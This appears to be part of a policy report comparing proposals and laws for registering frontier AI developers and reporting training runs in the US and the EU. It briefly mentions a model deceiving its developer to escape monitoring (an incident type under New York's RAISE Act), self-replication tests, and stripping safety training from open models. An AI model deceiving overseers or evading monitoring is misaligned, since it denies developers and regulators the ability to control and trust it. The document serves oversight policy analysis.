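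At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023). Licensing and registration are very different powers, and Altman wanted more than a register. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he proposed a national or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could withdraw a licence to enforce safety standards. He also asked that both the company and outsiders test models before release.

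Quartz's report on the hearing, *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, pointed out that it was unclear how a licence would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech. A duty to register is probably easier to defend than a ban on companies developing or publishing models without permission, though American law also limits what the government can force people to disclose.

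### A register first

Two publications in July 2023 argued for gathering information as a task in its own right. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and others, treats registration and reporting as ways to give regulators "visibility" into the development and use of frontier models. Without it, regulators may aim at the wrong targets, choose ineffective rules, or cause unintended harm. The paper proposes that governments require companies to report information, as they do in other industries, and that regulators or outside auditors examine the companies directly. At the time, most of what regulators knew about AI models came from private researchers, whose work the paper describes as valuable but no substitute for a government's own information.

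Six days later, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) set out a fuller design for a register. Gillian Hadfield researched technology and society at the University of Toronto. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the American think tank that published the proposal. Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company.

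They wanted each country to register large generative models above a threshold based on both capabilities and size, which could mean the number of parameters or the training compute. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, so the register would mainly cover the next generation of models. Other companies could test their models against GPT-4, but they could not easily compare sizes because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The authority would have had to set its own figure for size or get OpenAI's cooperation.

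A developer would have to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. The information would go to a secure government office, which in the United States might belong to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and officials would have to keep it confidential. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing laws, such as export controls, might allow the government to begin without new legislation.

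The strongest part of the plan was a ban on deploying or using an unregistered model. It would cover the developer and the companies, individuals and public bodies that bought the model's services. Customers could ask the developer for proof of registration, so the developer would lose business without it. Penalties for false or inadequate disclosure would include at least removal from the register.

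Under such a ban, removing a model from the register would take it off the legal market, just as losing a licence would. But a licensing office can withdraw a licence because a model is unsafe, while Hadfield and colleagues mention removal only for poor or deceptive disclosure. A developer that honestly described a dangerous model could apparently keep it on the market, unless the model broke some other law.

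The proposal nevertheless gave good reasons to begin with a register. A licence needs conditions, and the proposal argued that nobody yet understood well enough what these models could do, partly because new abilities and effects emerge when many people use them. Existing laws prohibited many of the worst uses, and a register would help officials enforce those laws by showing who was responsible for each model. Running it would also give civil servants the expertise to write better rules later.

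Hadfield and colleagues also made a democratic argument. In 2023, governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and each company could only guess what its competitors were building. Hadfield and colleagues considered it illegitimate for executives who answer to shareholders to be the only people with the information needed to decide how fast AI spreads and what tests it must pass.

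The authors expected that some uses, such as managing a power grid, might later need a licence, and they called registration the foundation for one. They contrasted their plan with the EU's draft AI Act at the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database and imposed further duties.

Hadfield and colleagues also argued that a register would separate responsible developers from those that deserve scrutiny, because most law-abiding companies would comply. This argument is less convincing, because an unregistered developer attracts attention only if somebody finds it, and they relied mainly on customers to ask for proof of registration. A criminal group that trained a model for its own use would have no customers, so finding it would take something closer to Shavit's inspections. Their proposal also did not clearly require registration before training, since its ban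 begins with deployment or use.

Hadfield also co-authored the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. It kept enforcement through customers but added a fine. The fine is useful because removing a widely used model from the register would also hurt everyone who depended on it, so an authority might hesitate to do so over a late or careless entry.

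These proposals all came from people at Western institutions who wrote in English, so they don't show whether Chinese scholars were also proposing to register large models. Shavit did cite an algorithm registry that China's internet regulator had already set up to oversee recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see online.

### Costs, secrets and competition

The proposers answered concerns about the burden on small firms mainly by suggesting a high threshold. Whittlestone and colleagues argued that reporting very large training runs would leave nearly all AI research and business unaffected, and they expected that cloud companies would need to investigate only a handful of customers. Hadfield and colleagues would require only developers of large models to register, although a small firm that used one would have to make sure that the developer had registered. A high threshold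 should work well for the first few years, but if it stayed fixed while chips became cheaper, the duty would gradually reach smaller companies.

To protect trade secrets, Hadfield and colleagues proposed confidentiality and strong protection against hackers. *Frontier AI Regulation* also calls for protecting the sensitive information companies report. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a description of a training method may be valuable to a competitor even without the model. Shavit's hashes would protect the company better, but an official would learn less from them. His scheme would also cost money, because chips must pause to save copies and companies must store enormous transcripts. He thought companies would accept a 1 percent increase in their spending on training compute much more readily than a 20 percent increase.

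The effect on competition is harder to deal with. Licensing can protect established companies, which can keep selling their models while a newcomer waits for permission. Altman's company, OpenAI, stood to benefit from this. At the hearing he said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the most powerful models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). This would spare start-ups at first, but one that caught up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious rival.

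In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark had warned that industry might capture the standards for assessing AI systems unless governments helped write them. A register involves less discretion than such standards, so it gives incumbents less to capture. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. She and her co-authors stressed that compliance should be easy for responsible companies. To protect newcomers, a law would also have to require the authority to accept any complete and truthful entry, but their proposal had no such rule.

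## What have US governments required developers to report?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a day before the scientists released the Oxford statement. Section 4.2 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models, including models they had not yet trained. The order lasted less than fifteen months. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but these deal mainly with safety plans, releases and accidents.

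### The federal order

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president keep American industry ready to supply the country's defence. The act lets the president demand information from companies, so Biden did not need a new law from Congress. Hadfield and colleagues had suggested a similar way to act without new legislation.

The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, covers companies that develop "dual-use foundation models" or show an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or easily could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Helping a non-expert make a biological weapon is one example. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

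1. any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
2. who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company protected them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever test results they already had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication.

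Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order let the Secretary decide which models and clusters were large enough to count, and set provisional thresholds until then:

| Object | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code | More than 10^23 operations |
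| Computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one and about a third of the training compute of GPT-3. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a model that specialises in biology could plausibly be dangerous in that field with far less compute than a general-purpose model needs.

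The cluster threshold roughly matches the general model threshold. At full speed, a cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At the 30 to 50 percent of top speed typical of real runs, it would take 23 to 39 days. Shavit's figures for the Nvidia H100 imply about 10^15 operations a second per chip, so the cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of them. A cluster half as large could do the same run in twice the time. The developer would then have to report the model, but the owner would not have to report the cluster, so officials could not rely on the list of clusters to find every large run.

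The order was less clear about when the duty began. It required information about planned training, but its provisional threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could have argued that the duty began only once training passed that threshold. That reading is probably wrong, because it would make the requirement to report planned training almost pointless. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse permission for a run or to stop one.

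### Quarterly notices

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to turn these duties into a regular procedure. Its proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, and the public had a month to comment.

The bureau's rule would have removed the doubt about timing by requiring companies to report "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to carry out within six months.

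1. The company emails a notice to the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. A notice due on 15 April must list everything planned up to 15 October.
2. The bureau replies with questions about training, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security.
3. The company answers within 30 days. If the answers are incomplete it has 14 days to correct them, and if the bureau wants something clarified it has seven.
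4. A company with nothing new to report must confirm this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop.

A company that decides in March to start training in September would have to include the run in its April notice, and officials could ask about security months before training began. But if it decides on 20 April to start on 1 June, the bureau would first hear of the run on 15 July, after six weeks of training. Such late decisions are probably rare for runs of this size, because the company has to secure the chips well in advance.

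The proposal is the closest that any US government has come to registering training runs as the Beijing statement requested. It set a compute threshold, which the Beijing signatories had left open, and it applied before training. It did not create a public list, and the Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

The bureau also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D does. Without this rule, a company could have halved its declared compute by counting the pair as one. The definition of training included later stages, such as learning from human feedback, but the text did not specify whether to add the stages together. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for later training, the total would be above the threshold,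 but each stage alone would be below it.

The bureau raised the minimum link speed for reportable clusters to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so owners of several connected data centres might have had to report them as one cluster. The bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all in technology and well resourced, exceeded the thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is a small burden for a company able to afford such a run, and the low number of companies matches what Whittlestone and colleagues expected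 of a high threshold.

Because the legal basis was a law about defence supply, the bureau had to explain how AI training related to it. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and safe from attack. It added that the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The argument works well for questions about supply and security, but it is more strained for questions about self-replication, which seem to have more to do with public safety than with military supply.

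### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies, because reports from American developers would not reveal a foreign company that rented American computers. The department proposed the rules in January 2024. This part of the order relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, which stem from an emergency that President Barack Obama declared in 2015.

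The order required rules under which American cloud companies would tell the department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to the cloud company, which would send it to the department. The resellers would also have to verify their own customers' identities. The provisional threshold combined the two figures for general models and clusters, covering runs above 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

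The owner of the computers would make the report, so officials would not have to rely on a foreign developer to report its own training run. But a cloud company can more easily see how many chips a customer rents than what the customer does with them. A customer could also split its work among several providers, none of which would see a run above the threshold.

### What the government collected

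The Commerce Department collected some information before the order ended. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The September proposal describes this survey and treats the quarterly notices as updates to it. Responses are subject to the duty of confidentiality, and there is no public record of how many companies answered or what they disclosed. It is possible that no company reported a run above 10^26 operations, since the bureau wrote eight months later that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

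President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly notices had not become law by then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, still listed them as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and no final version seems to have followed. The rules for cloud companies also appear never to have become final. There is no clear record that either proposal was withdrawn, but the department was no longer under instruction to finish them once the order was revoked.

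The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could use it to send another survey or revive the quarterly notices without asking Congress. That is an advantage of the method Biden chose, but the method also allowed his successor to end the programme by signing an order.

### California's two bills

While the Commerce Department was taking comments on its proposal, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general, so the attorney general might have learned of a run early. Developers would also have had to get an outside audit every year, have a procedure for reporting accidents within 72 hours, and be able to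 shut the model down. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train such a model.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Among other objections, he said it judged models by cost and size and could miss smaller specialised models that were just as dangerous.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations from a bill he had vetoed a year earlier but required much less of developers. Since January 2026, large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and protect employees who raise concerns.

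According to a comparison by Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The office also receives summaries of the risks that large developers find in their own internal use of a model. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but only after the developer has trained and assessed it. SB 53 doesn't create a register or allow the state to block a release. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

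### New York registers the companies

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. She then negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The first version covered companies that spent more than $100 million on compute, but the final version uses California's revenue test of $500 million for its heavier duties. A new company with rich investors and few customers might therefore spend several hundred million dollars on a training run without being "large" under the law.

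The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines its terms more carefully than Biden's order did. The count of 10^26 operations includes the original run and any later training the developer adds, so the Act would cover the two-stage model described above. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training with the intention of using that much compute.

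Unlike California, New York has a register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. On paper this is a strong rule. It resembles the ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, and it clearly covers development as well. But the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law on registration, asks for very little:

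- the company's name and any other names it uses;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its principal owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company or 50 percent of a public one;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The list does not include models, training runs or amounts of compute. A company could train five frontier models in the two years after registering and have nothing to add to its entry unless its owners, addresses or contacts changed, though it must renew the statement every two years. The state will publish the names of registered developers but not their contact details.

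The register does give officials a contact at each company, the basic benefit that McKernon and colleagues described. The regulator might also be able to add questions about training, because the law requires each statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It is uncertain whether a court would accept a long list of technical questions under a section about names and owners.

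A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company on the register. When a large developer fails to send a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This rule might also cover a missing registration. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. The requirement is registration rather than licensing because the section gives the regulator no ground for refusing a complete and truthful statement.

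New York's other duties largely follow California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and model reports as identical. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The reports don't have to include the training compute or the dates of the training run.

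Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the state's new testing centre, at Binghamton University, can study only what companies make public, and that the RAISE Act does not solve this problem for unreleased models. The Act does not give the centre access to those models, but officials could still learn from the summaries that a company had found a serious danger in one it was using internally.

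A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage, but one is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This corresponds closely to the Beijing signatories' red line on misleading a system's designers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2028 the regulator will publish only anonymous, combined information about them.

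Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish the short report and disclose incidents, but the section on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large developers. A smaller company that ignored these duties might therefore face no penalty under that section.

New York has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), citing the governor's announcement, dates the launch to 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* also describes the portal as already open. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, although Bot Mutiny notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company.

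### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which readers cannot tell from the published document alone. The Paypers mentions no registration requirement in Illinois.

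All three state laws require developers to report serious incidents as well as publish information. They differ from the federal measures mainly by omitting some of the federal requirements.

| Measure | Registers developers? | Reports to an authority | Publication | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly notices | No | Training plans, security, test results, clusters | None | Order ended in January 2025; notices apparently never final |
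| Rules for cloud companies | No | Foreign customers' training runs | None | Apparently never final |
| California SB 1047 | No | Redacted safety plan, incidents | Redacted safety plan | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | Incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework, model reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework, model reports | Registration open; law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
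| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Incidents | Safety framework | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

As of December 2026, no measure in force in the United States requires a developer to tell a government that it is about to start a particular training run. New York will know which companies train frontier models, and may learn of a model's risks once the company is using it. The federal notices would have covered the months before the company began using the model.

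### Federal pressure on the states

Even these narrower state rules face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm note, explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House recommended a single federal approach to Congress, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

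A presidential order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to strike it down. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), contains one argument that the government might use in court, which is that state laws sometimes regulate activity beyond the state's borders and so interfere with trade between states. New York's law is open to this objection because it applies to a model that a company trains in Texas and only offers in New York. However, the order's example is a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, which the order claims forces models to give false results. The government would find it much harder to make that claim about a requirement to report a company's name and owners.

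*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a special unit to enforce the act. Neither Congress nor a court had stopped the law by then, but either might still do so, especially Congress. If a federal rule on incident reports is at least as strict as the state's, the law allows the regulator to let developers follow the federal rule and send New York a copy. It has no similar arrangement for registration.

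### Voluntary federal schemes

The federal government still wants to see powerful models early. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyberattack abilities. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, agencies use a classified process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and developers can approach them about a system still under development. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

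The order uses a capability threshold as its trigger, whereas Biden's order used a compute threshold. A company that voluntarily approaches the agencies could reveal that it is working on a powerful model, but companies can choose not to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licensing or approval before release.

Some of the federal arrangements are not public. On 4 August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Companies may have privately agreed to tell officials about training runs, but there is no public evidence of this.

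The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, is public and very short. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats.
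2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies during training, unlike most of the reports published under state law, but the information stays within the company, its auditor and its board. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no compute threshold and no promise to report a training run to the government, before or after it starts. The accord is not a law, and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the government does not choose the auditor or the testing method.

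The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did only that, companies would have to carry out audits, but officials would still have no list of models or training runs. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

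## What must developers notify to the European Commission?

A company that plans to offer a powerful model in the European Union may have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before training ends, and sometimes before it starts. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, has required this since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

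The Act places this duty on the model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider wherever it is based, even if it gives the model away. An American company that sells Europeans access to its model over the internet is a provider, and so is a Chinese company that uploads its model for Europeans to download.

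### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this threshold on eight widely used small models, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft set a lower threshold, which the Commission raised because several of the models behind it came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

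The 10^23 FLOP threshold is an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, not a strict test. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does one job. An unusually versatile model would be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

Developers must notify the Commission about a smaller class of models, those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

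### When the notice falls due

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify from the moment the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before it starts the main pre-training run, because companies reserve their chips in advance. The two weeks begin if the estimate is above 10^25. Otherwise, the provider must keep track of its compute in case the total later passes the threshold.

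If a company estimates on 1 March that a run starting on 10 March will take 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, its notice is due by 15 March, five days after training starts. If it had made the estimate in January, the notice would have been due before the run began. When a company decides on a run late, officials will usually learn of it sooner under this deadline than they would have under the quarterly notices proposed in the United States.

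The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, providers should in particular give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and explain how they calculated it. They do not have to give the start and end dates of training, the location of the computers or the security around them, all of which Belfield proposes that companies disclose. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, which the European Commission uses to keep such documents confidential.

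This early warning has two limits. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that trains a model with no intention of offering it in the EU does not appear to have to notify the Commission, however large the run.

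The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for other people, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. It is less clear whether this covers a developer that uses an unreleased model only to help build the next one.

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Grok 4, released in July 2025, has this extra time if it was available in the EU from the start. The Commission treats anything a provider later builds on the same pre-training run as the same model, so updated versions would have the extra time too.

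### What counts as training compute

The Act adds up the compute from all stages of training, a point the American proposal left open. The guidelines tell providers to include any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by another model). If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

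For example, a company might use 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 0.9 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.04 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission.

The guidelines let providers leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming;
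- experiments that only teach the staff something, or whose results the company discards;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the company uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during fine-tuning.

According to Epoch AI's figures, excluding experiments leaves a large part of a developer's compute out of the count. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how capable one model is. The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend on that ground, because a small model can inherit abilities from a parent model that took far more compute to produce. If the provider keeps the parent model's outputs private, it must still count the compute used to generate them.

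Providers can choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. It must document its assumptions so officials can check them later. Using less precise arithmetic does not lower the total, because the guidelines count every operation equally.

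### Disputing the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It should include actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add anything else relevant to the model's abilities, such as its architecture, size and training methods. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

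The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument for lifting the heavier duties because, in its view, a model that a provider has made safer still poses systemic risks that the provider has to keep managing. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

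The argument is most likely to succeed for a model just above the threshold. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute was fifty times the threshold, so a company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could plausibly show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

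Under this procedure, officials may learn the most about the models that matter least. A provider that disputes the classification has to describe its model in some detail, while one that accepts it can send little more than a number and a method.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model without a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the results of capability tests and the number of users. As adopted in 2024, the annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have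 access to the model.

The Commission could designate a capable model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. The EU therefore has both kinds of trigger that the Beijing signatories mentioned, compute and capability, although the Commission will usually need a finished model to assess before it can designate one.

A provider's heavier duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. If a provider passed the 10^25 threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and the provider can be fined. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, rather than from when the Commission informs the provider.

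### Copies and modified models

The Commission's guidelines partly settle who is responsible for copies and derivatives of a model, which the Oxford statement left open. A website that only hosts a copy of someone else's model is not its provider. A company that trains the model further becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification is significant, which the Commission takes to mean that it used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

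For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily must notify the Commission.

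Further training can also push a smaller model over the threshold. If a company trained DeepSeek-V3 further using another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be a provider, because this is well over a third of the original 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also appear to require the company to count the original training, which would bring the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the one-third test. Someone who used a little compute to remove an open model's safety training would probably not have to notify the Commission, even if the result was more dangerous than the original. The Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant, because the one-third test is another indicator that allows exceptions. But it would first have to find the modified model, and the modifier has no clear reason under the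 rule to report it.

### Records and the public list

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation even if their models are far below 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore have that figure on record, but it only has to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request.

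Many open-weight models are exempt from this duty. To qualify, the provider must release the model free of charge under a genuinely open licence and publish its parameters and the main information about its architecture and use. The model must also not be classed as posing systemic risk. There may be no official record of the training compute for an open model just below 10^25 FLOP, though the provider must still publish a summary of its training data.

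Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This is the closest thing in the Act to a public register of powerful models. The Article does not specify what an entry must contain or mention training compute, dates or test results, so the models' names might be enough. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and a company could argue that the existence of a model still in training is a trade secret.

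### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

The European Parliament originally wanted something closer to an ordinary register. Its negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023, would have required providers to enter their foundation models (roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models) in an EU database, with no compute threshold. Each entry would have described the model's capabilities, its data sources, and the computing power and time that training required. A month later, Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential register with this draft.

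The compute threshold emerged in autumn 2023, when Parliament negotiated with the member states and the Commission. Spain, which chaired the talks for the member states, promoted a tiered system with stricter duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The December agreement kept binding rules, and models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were presumed to belong to the upper tier. The final Act kept the EU database but applied it to high-risk systems, a category that depends mostly on how people use a system.

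The European Commission later explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which it said cost tens of millions of euros to train and were being developed by only a handful of companies. This explains why the threshold is high, but not why the negotiators chose 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25. It also isn't a record of what they discussed.

The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms allow a company to build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is instead a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings more companies above 10^25 without putting them among the leaders.

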